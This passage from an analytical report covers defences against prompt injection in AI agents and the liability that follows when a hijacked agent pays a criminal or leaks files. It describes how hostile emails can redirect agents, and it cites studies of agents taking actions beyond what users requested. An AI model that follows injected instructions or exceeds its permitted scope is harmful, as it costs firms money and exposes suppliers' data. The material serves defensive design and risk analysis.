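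*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also labels data and enforces policies outside the model. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the agent choose its next step after each tool result. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about its contents.

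If the agent opens the variable and reads the text, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. FIDES can make an exception for very short answers. For example, the agent may ask whether an email contains a meeting request and receive only yes or no. An attacker can still cause the wrong answer, but can't use it to give the agent a new task.

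Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With policies on, no attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. Adding the policies to the ordinary agent reduced its task completion from 84% to 42%, averaged over the four task groups. FIDES completed 50% under the same policies, so hiding untrusted data recovered some of the lost tasks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the completion rate was higher still.

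In banking, task completion fell from 99% for the unprotected agent to 53% for FIDES. Many of these failures were by design. The tasks asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, such as paying a bill, but the agent could no longer make payments after reading an untrusted file. This is a problem for the purchasing assistant because invoices are payment requests from outsiders. The employee would have to ask the assistant to pay matching invoices, as in the example, rather than to deal with whatever is in the mailbox.

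### When the task changes halfway

AgentDojo is fairly kind to a fixed plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, counted only six of its 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software work and daily life that all require this. Each also includes a useful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before checkout. These are their results with GPT-4o:

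| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text for the model | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT | Sets an initial plan, with a validator that can allow changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses an allow-list of tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
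| CaMeL | Fixes the plan at the start | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security here is useless to the firm because the agent never finishes a task. Allow-lists have a similar problem. Tool Filter, for example, removed tools that looked irrelevant to the request but were needed later.

Newer models don't improve CaMeL's score on these tasks. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) again reports zero for all three models tested. But Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so the zero shows a limit on what CaMeL can do and doesn't estimate how it would perform across a normal week. To estimate that, a firm could go through a month of its own requests and count how many made the agent change its plan after reading something. Matching invoices to orders would rarely count, while sorting out a supplier's complaint usually would.

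### Human approval and its own failure

A person can approve an action that no fixed rule could safely allow, which is why Meta makes its exception. Stripe also sends sensitive actions to a person, including changes to production systems and messages to large groups. With approval, the agent keeps all three parts of the trifecta but can't use the third without a person's consent. The company loses speed and unattended work, and the protection lasts only as long as the person keeps checking the requests.

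Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of its coding agent's permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they do object when a decision seems worth their attention.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

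Anthropic had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything they owned, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But even if real employees caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half.

A smaller study found people more alert. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They saw few prompts, all in plain language, and spent about eight seconds on each. The two studies measure different things,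 since the seven actions were unwanted extras rather than attacks, but the gap between their results is consistent with short, readable requests being helpful.

Yan let another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but this group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison a little. Even so, filling a settings page with "ask me" postpones every hard decision, and people may feel that they have already dealt with them.

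The pattern looks similar outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

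More approval requests can make a company less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets 300, and argues that the second is more likely to approve the one malicious action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers exploiting this by wearing reviewers down or giving them harmless-looking summaries.

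Stripe lets agents queue requests for a person to review together, and make reversible changes immediately, with an option to undo them. Undo is less useful for payments, since the money may be gone. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. In an early test, its automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

The reviewer also needs the right information to judge an action, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action itself. For a payment, the reviewer needs to see whether the account differs from the one the firm paid last month.

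A firm can test whether its approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they refuse, and including some deliberately incorrect proposals that the system blocks if a reviewer approves them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says the reviewer shouldn't be someone who benefits from approval, which in purchasing would exclude an employee who wants to finish processing the invoices.

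### Three versions of the purchasing assistant

The firm could make its assistant read-only, restrict its destinations, or require approval for payments:

| Version | What it can no longer do | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only: mailbox and files, no browser or payment tool | Pay invoices, check deliveries online, reply to suppliers | Distort the summary so that an employee pays a bad invoice |
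| Restricted destinations: listed carriers' sites, and payments only to accounts on file | Pay a new supplier or a changed account, use an unlisted carrier, research prices on the open web | Get a supplier on file paid too much or too early, or hide data in text sent to a permitted recipient |
| Approval for payments: all four connectors, but a person confirms each payment | Pay overnight or clear a large batch without waiting for someone | Steal data through the browser, or get a payment past a tired reviewer |

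The read-only version keeps much of the assistant's value because comparing invoices with purchase orders is the tedious part. It can list the invoices that match and give the reasons for holding the others. The firm also has to block outside images and clickable outside links in the chat window. An employee who pays from the list without opening the invoices is still relying on text that an attacker may have influenced.

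With restricted destinations, the assistant can complete all the work of the ordinary Tuesday. It pays the three matching invoices to known accounts and holds the fourth because a listed carrier shows the shipment in transit. Both versions of the hostile email fail because the attacker's website isn't on the list and the attacker's account isn't on file. This protection works only if the assistant can't edit the supplier register. The firm should also have the payment system fill in the payment reference from the invoice record, so that the assistant can't put private data there.

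Requiring approval only for payments would not prevent the theft of the price lists, though a manager might find this option the most reassuring. To meet Meta's exception, a person would have to approve web requests as well as payments, or the firm would have to restrict the browser.

The second and third versions work better together. Suppose the firm pays 400 invoices a month, and ten involve a new or changed account. If every payment needs approval, the reviewer gets 400 requests, nearly all routine. If payments to known accounts go through automatically up to a set amount, the reviewer gets only those ten and any unusually large payments. A criminal's request to send money to a new account would then have to go through the reviewer, who has time to phone the supplier on a number the firm already had.

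### Which tasks need all three parts

A task needs all three parts of the trifecta when an outsider's words must affect what private information leaves the company. For example, an agent answering a supplier who disputes a bill has to quote the contract, and an agent answering a customer's question about an order has to look up the record. Negotiation by email is even harder to safeguard, because each message from the other side changes what the firm wants to reveal. The agent can't do these tasks if any of the three parts is removed. A company can limit the agent to one customer's records and one recipient, and have a person check unusual replies, but it still relies partly on the model to resist injected instructions.

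Many other tasks combine private data, outsiders' text and a way to send information out only because the same assistant does everything in one session. Summarising an inbox or preparing for a meeting doesn't require sending anything out. Market research requires the web, but seldom the firm's contracts. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read what strangers write, but it doesn't need to run commands, as Cline's could, or open private repositories, as the agent in the GitHub demonstration did.

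Lecture slides from UT Austin suggest identifying which source of risk the task makes unavoidable, then removing a different one. An agent reviewing a stranger's code has to read untrusted text, so it should run without access to secrets or without a network connection.

Paying routine invoices falls between the two groups. The assistant has to read outsiders' text and move money, but the firm knows nearly all the legitimate accounts in advance. Checking a delivery requires even less access. A separate session could take a tracking number, open the carrier's site without access to the mailbox or files, and return one of three answers: delivered, in transit or unknown. The assistant that handles the contracts would then not need a browser.

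## Who bears the loss when an agent is hijacked

When a hijacked agent pays a criminal or leaks a file, the company that connected it usually bears most of the loss. Its contract with the agent vendor limits what it can recover, its bank has normally carried out a valid instruction, and the people whose data leaked can claim against the company. Payments are a partial exception, because card and consumer rules already set out who pays for some kinds of fraud.

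Suppose the hostile email makes the purchasing assistant pay the attacker $88,000, about the size of the invoices in the campaign that Sublime Security found. The assistant also sends out a file of agreed prices, which includes the names, phone numbers and bank details of some sole traders who supply the firm. The firm pays its agent vendor $30,000 a year.

The employee who typed the request will probably lose no money, since employers normally absorb the cost of an honest mistake. The firm may well have to pay the invoice twice, because the first payment never reached the real supplier.

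### What the agent vendor owes

A firm can recover losses from the vendor under the contract only if it shows that the vendor broke a promise, and standard contracts contain few promises that a hijacking would break. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic warrants only that it is authorised to sign the contract and that signing breaks none of its corporate rules, and it provides the service "as is". In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI goes slightly further and warrants that its services will materially match their documentation. That warranty is of limited use if the documentation warns about prompt injection.

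OpenAI doesn't make even this promise for some connected features. It labels a feature "Elevated Risk" when the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address its dangers, most often prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, customers get these features on an optional, early-access basis, without the standard representations and warranties.

Customers may lose more from the "early access" label than from the missing warranty. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) class anything offered on an early-access basis as a beta service and exclude it from any indemnity. Under the services agreement, OpenAI has no liability for beta services. If Elevated Risk features count as beta services, as the wording suggests, a firm that turns one on would have no claim against OpenAI for resulting losses, rather than a limited one.

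Other vendors also accept less liability for unfinished features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. Google Cloud accepts at most $25,000 in liability for features it hasn't formally released, and tells customers not to process personal data with them. A firm that connected such a feature to its purchasing mailbox would go against that advice, because emails contain personal data such as senders' names and addresses.

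This is the most the firm could recover under the standard terms, even if it proved that the vendor was at fault:

| Vendor | Standard paid service | Beta or preview feature |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 months' fees ($30,000) | $1,000 |
| OpenAI | 12 months' payments ($30,000) | Nothing |
| Microsoft | 12 months' fees for that product ($30,000) | No warranty, and $5,000 if the product is free |
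| Google Cloud | Set by the customer's main agreement | That limit or $25,000, whichever is less |

At best, then, the firm gets back about a third of the false payment. If competitors use the leaked prices to underbid it, the firm gets nothing for that harm under the Anthropic and Microsoft terms, which exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. OpenAI allows a claim for indirect losses if it has breached its own security measures, but the limit of 12 months' payments still applies.

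OpenAI's and Microsoft's liability limits do not apply to gross negligence. Anthropic's standard terms have no such exception, although the governing law may supply one. A copy of the Microsoft Customer Agreement published with a British public contract also lifts the limit for breaches of confidentiality, but keeps it for liability related to customer data. If criminals had used the EchoLeak flaw to take files through Copilot before Microsoft fixed it, the limit would probably still have applied to claims by customers on these terms.

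Vendors readily take on only one kind of claim, which is intellectual property. All four agree, with conditions, to defend customers if someone alleges that the service infringes a copyright or patent. This protection doesn't help after a hijacking, and vendors can withdraw it. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reported that Microsoft removed its copyright commitment from Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, in June 2026 without announcing the change. Microsoft revised its AI terms again on 15 November, according to its *Summary of Changes* (2026). It keeps the terms fixed for the length of a subscription but may attach new ones to new features, so a firm that adds an agent feature during a subscription should read the terms again.

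The customer may also have to indemnify the vendor, for example if a supplier sues the vendor over the leaked prices. Microsoft's agreement requires customers to defend Microsoft if their use of a product "harms a third party". Anthropic requires the same for claims related to data the customer provided, and OpenAI for claims related to the customer's content or applications. None of the three applies its liability limit to these duties, so the firm could recover no more than $30,000 from the vendor while owing it an unlimited amount. Anthropic excuses customers to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of the law.

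Limits of this kind are common in business software, and the case for them is reasonable. A vendor that earns $30,000 from a customer can't sensibly guarantee everything in the customer's bank account, and it doesn't choose which systems the customer connects. But the vendor trains the model and sets the defaults, and a customer can't fix a model that follows instructions in hostile text. Large buyers can try to negotiate better terms, but a firm spending $30,000 a year probably can't.

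### The connector's maker

If the firm seeks compensation from the maker of the mail connector, it will probably find that the connector worked properly. It fetched five emails, as the assistant asked, and the payment connector sent a valid instruction. A maker is easier to blame if it hid instructions in a tool description or left a security flaw, but many MCP servers are free, open-source programs whose licences disclaim all liability. The WhatsApp connector in Invariant Labs' demonstration came from a personal GitHub account, whose owner might not be able to pay damages.

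The agent vendors take no responsibility for third-party connectors. OpenAI, which calls ChatGPT's connectors "apps", says customers use them at their own risk and tells them to enable only those they know and trust. Microsoft assumes "no responsibility or liability whatsoever" for products that aren't its own. Under the *Terms of use* for Copilot connectors, Microsoft provides the connectors it makes itself "as is" and accepts no liability for errors that occur while they send customer data to an outside service.

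Vendors protect themselves against app makers. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), anyone who builds an app must cover OpenAI's losses from claims about it, with no stated limit, while OpenAI's own liability to the developer is capped at $100. Anthropic requires makers to warrant that software in its directory is lawful and follows its policy, and an earlier version of its terms also required them to indemnify Anthropic. These promises make it more likely that a careless maker pays the vendor, but they don't help the customer, who isn't a party to them.

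The firm may also have built the connector itself, as Block's engineers did for Goose. It then has nobody to claim against, and if the connector is for ChatGPT, the firm owes OpenAI a developer's duties as well as a customer's.

### Suppliers, sole traders and the law

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so the vendor's liability limit doesn't stop a supplier or a sole trader from suing the vendor. But they will usually start with the firm that bought the agent, because they gave their data to that firm.

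Courts have been reluctant to excuse companies that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The claim was small, the decision doesn't bind other courts, and no attacker was involved. A company whose agent was hijacked could argue that it was a victim too and had taken reasonable care, though that argument gets weaker as vendors publish more warnings about prompt injection.

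American courts have dealt with something close to the false payment. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker got into a car dealer's email and sent the buyer new bank details. The buyer, which already had the cars, wired about $736,000 to the hacker. The appeals court sent the case back for a trial on whether each side had taken ordinary care, so that the loss could fall on whichever was better placed to prevent it. The firm in the purchasing example might be able to share the loss with its supplier if the attacker wrote from the supplier's hacked mailbox, but probably not if the attacker only imitated the supplier.

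The sole traders have separate recourse where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's data-protection law, applies. The purchasing firm is the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the agent vendor is normally a processor, which handles the data on the firm's behalf. The firm must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the sole traders if the risk to them is high.

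The sole traders can also claim compensation. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about Bulgaria's tax agency that a data controller has to prove its security was appropriate, although a breach alone doesn't prove that it wasn't. The court also held that fear of misuse can count as damage. A firm that gave its assistant an open web browser and the supplier register in the same session might struggle to prove that this was appropriate, given how well known the danger is. Each claim is likely to be small, though, and some sole traders won't bother.

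Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, that "the vendor is never the answer" and that the organisation that switched the agent on is responsible for what it does. This fairly describes the effect of most contracts, but it overstates the law. Under the GDPR, a processor is directly liable for breaching its own duties, including keeping data reasonably secure, and no contract with the customer removes an individual's right to claim. Illumio sells products for containing attacks, so it benefits when customers feel responsible for them.

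### A named person

According to Zorz, Nandakumara said that British financial regulators, through the senior managers regime, and their Australian counterpart, APRA, expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. He would make that person the business leader who approved the agent's use, and leave the security chief in charge of what the agent can access and how fast someone can stop it.

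A manufacturer isn't subject to these rules, but it could copy them. At the purchasing firm, the finance director who wanted invoices paid automatically would have to sign for the risk. That seems better than the usual arrangement, in which one person gains from the connection and another answers for it. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, a security vendor. Of those surveyed, 69% worried about their own liability for incidents involving insiders, which most of them take to include AI agents, and 74% thought their board didn't clearly understand the risk.

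A named person can do little without records. In a survey of 1,100 technology and security decision-makers that Zorz covers, 84% claimed they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. A firm that can't do this might not be able to explain to a court, a regulator or an insurer why its assistant paid the wrong account.

### Did the firm authorise the payment?

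Whether a bank must refund a payment usually depends on whether the customer authorised it. This is hard to decide when an agent has been hijacked, because the customer gave the agent permission to make payments but didn't want this one.

For transfers between businesses, American law mostly avoids the question. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, it works roughly as follows:

1. The bank and the firm agree on a security procedure, such as a login and a one-time code.
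2. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm is bound by the payment order, even if nobody at the firm authorised it.
3. The firm can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order didn't come from someone it had entrusted with payments, or from someone who got in through its own systems.

The purchasing firm would probably fail at the third step. The attack arrived through its mailbox and used credentials it had given to the assistant. The rule exists to make customers responsible for weaknesses on their own side, though a lawyer could argue that writing an email isn't the same as gaining access to the firm's systems. Showing that the account belonged to a stranger wouldn't help the firm, because a bank that doesn't notice a mismatch between name and number may go by the number. The firm therefore loses the $88,000 unless the bank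 can recall the money in time. Trellix's respondents took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, Pogorelec reports, and a thief needs much less time than that to move money on.

Consumers have more protection. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or password within two business days, and generally to $500 if they report it later. But CBA, an American association whose members include banks, concluded after a symposium with banks, technology companies and consumer advocates that these rules have an "uncertain application to agentic payments".

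The official commentary on the act can support both sides. If a consumer lends a card to a relative who spends more than agreed, the consumer is liable for all of it until they tell the bank to stop. If a thief gets the card or its details by fraud, the transfer is unauthorised. A hijacked agent is like the relative in that the consumer willingly gave it access, but it is also like a thief's tool because a criminal directed the payment. The theft comparison seems closer, because a stranger chose the payee and took the money, whereas the relative chose to overspend.

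Federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability to $50 if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority means the cardholder's own conduct made the use look permitted. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama court held the cardholder liable for it. A bank could similarly argue that a cardholder is liable when an agent exceeds a spending limit that exists only in its instructions. Business cardholders start with the same $50 protection, but a company that issues cards to ten or more employees can waive it in its contract with the bank.

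Merchants often absorb the loss when a customer disputes an online card payment, so they care who is liable for a hijacked agent's purchases. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports that the retailer Target has changed its terms so that purchases by a customer's agent count as "authorized by you". The new terms could help Target argue against a refund, but they can't settle the dispute, because the customer's bank never agreed to them and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it.

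Agent vendors agree with the merchants on this point. OpenAI makes users responsible for transactions its agents carry out for them, and tells them to monitor their accounts and report errors to their bank or payment provider. A consumer whose agent paid a criminal may still get the money back from the bank or the merchant, but not from the agent's vendor.

*From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the American privacy think tank FPF, finds that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already applies to purchases by agents, including mistaken ones. Under the act, two programs can form a binding contract without a human reviewing it. An individual can undo some errors made while dealing with another party's program if that program offered no chance to correct them. This rule protects a shopper who mistypes a quantity on a website, but it does much less for a firm whose own agent orders the wrong goods.

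### What insurance covers

How much the firm's insurance pays may depend on how the insurer reads the policy. A typical American crime policy covers losses when a criminal impersonates the firm to its bank. Cover for payments that a criminal tricks an employee into sending is often separate, with a much lower limit. The false $88,000 payment doesn't fit either description well, because the instruction came from the firm's own systems and the employee never saw the criminal's message. If the firm has $1 million of cover for impersonation and $50,000 for deception, the insurer might pay the whole $88,000 less the deductible, at most $50,000, or nothing because no employee was deceived.

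A cyber policy is more likely to help with the leaked file, since it usually covers investigators, notices to the people affected and their claims. But many such policies require "unauthorised access", and an insurer could argue that the assistant was authorised to open the file. A firm should get written confirmation from its insurer of whether such a leak is covered before it connects an assistant to its systems.

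General liability insurance has become less useful for AI losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can add to exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. These exclusions matter little to the purchasing firm, because general liability policies don't normally cover stolen money and many already exclude leaked data. They would matter more to a company whose hijacked agent damaged a customer's machinery.

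### Signed mandates and spending tokens

Two payment protocols from September 2025 are meant to define in advance what an agent may buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates, while the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, relies on limited-use tokens.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The employee's device signs a document with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to buy 200 pairs of work gloves for at most $900. In the version of AP2 that Google first published, the purchase goes like this:

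1. The shop prepares a cart with the items, the price and its own identity, and signs it.
2. The employee's device displays the cart, and the employee approves it with a signature. The result is a cart mandate.
3. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether a human was present.

If the employee wants the assistant to buy the gloves overnight, they sign an intent mandate instead, which sets conditions such as the type of product, the maximum price and an expiry date. The assistant can then make a purchase that meets these conditions without asking again.

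A hijacked assistant can't change the price or the shop after the employee has signed, because the signature would no longer match. It can still show the employee the wrong cart to sign. With an intent mandate, it can also buy from a criminal's shop that sells gloves for $899, unless the mandate names the permitted shops.

A signed mandate is evidence that can count against the customer, though it doesn't decide who pays for a bad purchase. Without a mandate, the firm can say that it never approved the purchase. If a tired employee has signed the criminal's cart, the bank can prove that someone at the firm approved it. But people often approve requests without checking them, so some signatures will say little about whether the signer knew what was being bought.

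The protocol from OpenAI and Stripe limits the damage more directly. When the buyer confirms a purchase, Stripe issues a shared payment token, which stands in for the buyer's card. The token works with only one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The agent passes it to the seller without seeing the card number, and the seller takes the payment and handles any refund.

The most an attacker can take through tokens is the sum of their limits. If the assistant holds three tokens, for $4,000, $2,500 and $1,500, that is $8,000, and the attacker would have to be one of the three sellers to get any of it. If the assistant had unrestricted access to the payment system, an attacker could take the whole balance. The weak point is again confirmation, when a hijacked agent could ask for a token for the wrong seller.

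Tokens would be of limited use to the purchasing assistant, because they are designed for buying from a shop and the assistant mostly pays invoices by bank transfer. Letting it pay only accounts on file, with a limit for each, has a similar effect to using tokens.

### Are payment connectors more restricted?

If clearly assigned losses lead to tighter controls, vendors should restrict payment connectors more than email or file connectors. The rules about who pays for a stolen payment are incomplete, but they are much more definite than those for a leaked contract. The published policies of two large vendors match the prediction:

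| Connector's purpose | OpenAI apps | Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring money | Barred | Barred without Anthropic's written permission |
| Handling payment card data | Barred, but an app may link to the seller's own checkout | No separate rule |
| Reading email or company files | Allowed, with general privacy and security duties | Allowed, with general privacy and security duties |

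OpenAI's ban applies both to its public directory and to custom connectors that a company creates for itself in ChatGPT's developer mode. The purchasing firm could connect its mailbox and contracts to ChatGPT, but a connector that pays invoices would break the terms. Anthropic's policy applies only to software in its directories, so it doesn't cover a firm that writes its own payment server for Claude.

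At least one connector appears to be an exception. PromptArmor's *Privacy.com Connector Risk* lists a connector, added in May 2026, that lets Claude create virtual payment cards. Creating a card isn't quite transferring money, but one of the connector's tools appears to return the full card number, which is enough to spend with. Anthropic may have given its permission. The cards can also be limited to one merchant or one purchase and have a spending limit, so even this connector has tighter controls than a normal mailbox connector, which has no equivalent of a single-use card.

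The prediction therefore holds for these two vendors, but assigned liability may not be the reason. Other possible reasons are that moving other people's money can require a licence and that transfers are hard to reverse. OpenAI also has its own payment product, ChatGPT Wallet, and might prefer customers to use it. Anthropic's list of unsupported uses includes software that shows advertisements and most software that generates images, which have little to do with stolen money, so the list partly reflects the kind of product the company wants.

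A comparison within OpenAI's rules better supports the liability explanation. OpenAI bars apps from handling payment card details and health records protected by US law. A hijacked agent could read and leak either like any other file, without a tool that moves money. But unlike an ordinary contract or price list, these data are covered by outside rules that set how companies must protect them and the consequences if they don't. For other sensitive personal data, OpenAI asks only that developers stay within users' reasonable expectations and get consent where the law requires it. No such outside rules cover the purchasing firm's price file, and an app may read it as soon as the firm switches the app on.

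## Why customers connect agents anyway

A company that connects an agent benefits from it every working day. The loss from a hijacking is uncertain, and people outside the company may bear part of it, so a company can gain from a connection that does more harm than good overall.

### The decision as a formula

A customer that counts only its own gains and losses will connect an agent if:

B − C > s × N × p × L

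B is the yearly benefit and C is the yearly cost of safeguards, including the useful work they prevent. N is the number of hostile items, such as emails, that reach the agent in a year. Each has a small chance p of succeeding and causes a loss L if it does. The customer bears a share s of that loss.

A hypothetical company's agent brings in $500,000 a year, and the company spends nothing on safeguards. The agent receives 20 hostile emails a year, each with a 0.5% chance of succeeding, and each success costs $10 million. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.005, or 0.1 a year, so the total expected loss is $1 million a year. The company bears 30% of this, or $300,000, and others bear the rest. It connects the agent because the $500,000 benefit exceeds its own expected loss, even though the total expected loss is twice the benefit.

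A company might bear only 30% of the loss from a leak of customers' personal data, if most of the customers never claim compensation. For a false payment, 30% would be much too low, because the firm that paid usually bears nearly all of the loss. The invented company would not connect the agent if its share of the loss were above 50%.

The same arithmetic can put a company off a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose that for $250,000 a year the company could cut the chance of success per email from 0.5% to 0.1%:

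| Per year | No safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of safeguard | $0 | $250,000 |
| Company's expected loss | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Company's net gain | $200,000 | $190,000 |
| Other people's expected loss | $700,000 | $140,000 |
| Net result for everyone | −$500,000 | +$50,000 |

The safeguard would make everyone together $550,000 better off, but the company would lose $10,000 by buying it.

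Experience is unlikely to change the company's mind. The company has a 90% chance of avoiding a successful attack in any one year, and about a 61% chance of avoiding one for five years. If it does, its managers could cite that record in support of their decision, and they would see no sign that the decision was bad for everybody else.

The decision also depends heavily on p. With the other numbers unchanged, the company should stay disconnected if p is above about 0.83%, and single-attempt success rates for current models are above that in some cases and below it in others. Expected values also don't show how large the loss could be in a single year. The company's share of the loss from one successful attack is $3 million, or six years of benefit. That could bankrupt a small firm, leaving other people with even more of the loss.

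### Four explanations

Companies might connect agents for any of four reasons, and each affects the formula differently:

| Explanation | In the formula | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A sound bet | The benefit exceeds even the full expected loss | Companies start with low-stakes tasks, know what their agents can reach and stop projects that look too risky |
| Ignorance of the risk | The company's estimate of N, p or L is too low | Decision-makers are unworried, and pull back when they learn more |
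| Losses falling on others | s is well below 1 | Companies guard their own money better than other people's data |
| A split inside the firm | The person who decides has a different B and s from the company | The people who approve agents are not the ones who answer for security |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same company. A finance director might be right that using an agent to match invoices is worth the risk, while knowing very little about what the agent can open.

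Most of the evidence comes from surveys sponsored by companies that sell security products. These sponsors benefit most when leaders say they are worried but unprotected, and most of these surveys found roughly that. Comparing two answers in the same survey is therefore more useful than looking at any single alarming percentage.

### Do decision-makers know about the danger?

Security staff recognise that agents carry risks. According to Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 92% of security leaders are concerned about the security implications of agents across their workforce. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* covers a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by Rubrik, which sells data-security software. In that survey, 86% expected agents to outpace their organisation's safeguards within a year. According to TechRadar's *Love and hate*,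 a SailPoint survey of 353 IT professionals with security duties found that 98% of organisations planned to expand their use of agents, even though respondents saw them as a growing risk.

People outside security departments are also aware of the risk. Docker's *The Security Gap in Agents* reports on a survey of more than 800 decision-makers and people who influence purchases. When asked about the security challenges of MCP servers, 46% chose detecting and fixing weaknesses such as indirect prompt injection, and only 1% said they hadn't yet evaluated MCP security closely. Docker nevertheless concludes that most teams adopt MCP in "leap-of-faith mode". Either that conclusion is too harsh, or many respondents overstated how closely they had evaluated MCP security.

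Companies know much less about their own agents. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave each agent just the access its task required. So at least 61% were confident without having limited their agents this way.

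That gap shrinks if we count only the 48.5% who were very confident, since "somewhat confident" is probably a lukewarm answer. The smallest possible overlap then falls to about 16%. Even so, 38% of respondents gave agents broad standing access that someone reviews only periodically, and almost 11% gave them every permission held by the person who set them up. Randolph Barr, Cequence's security chief, thinks the confidence usually comes from compliance, because people assume that following the approval process makes an agent secure.

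Many companies seem to know that prompt injection exists without knowing how exposed they are. EMA's Christopher Steffen concluded that "the gap isn't a lack of awareness" but one between written rules and what companies enforce, and he is right about awareness of the general danger. But 47% of EMA's respondents couldn't reliably list the agents running in their organisation, and a company can't estimate L without knowing which agents it has or what they can reach.

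### How much of this is a sound bet?

Some of what companies do looks like sensible risk-taking. The most common uses in Docker's survey were internal: improving software delivery (38%), automating security work (35%), automating general processes (34%) and writing or reviewing code (31%). Docker describes these as areas where feedback is quick and risk is controlled. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) also reports that EMA's respondents had indefinitely paused or discontinued 30% of their agent pilots, and that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of those cases.

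Companies also accept similar risks from people. In the Trellix survey of security chiefs, 95% of companies had linked an agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year, though Pogorelec points out that this includes incidents of any severity. On average, AI accounted for 28% of insider incidents, careless staff for 43% and malicious staff for 29%. Companies don't cut employees off from email because some of them make mistakes, so a manager could reasonably treat an agent as another fallible worker. The comparison is less reassuring if one hostile email can fool every copy of the agent, since employees tend to make different mistakes.

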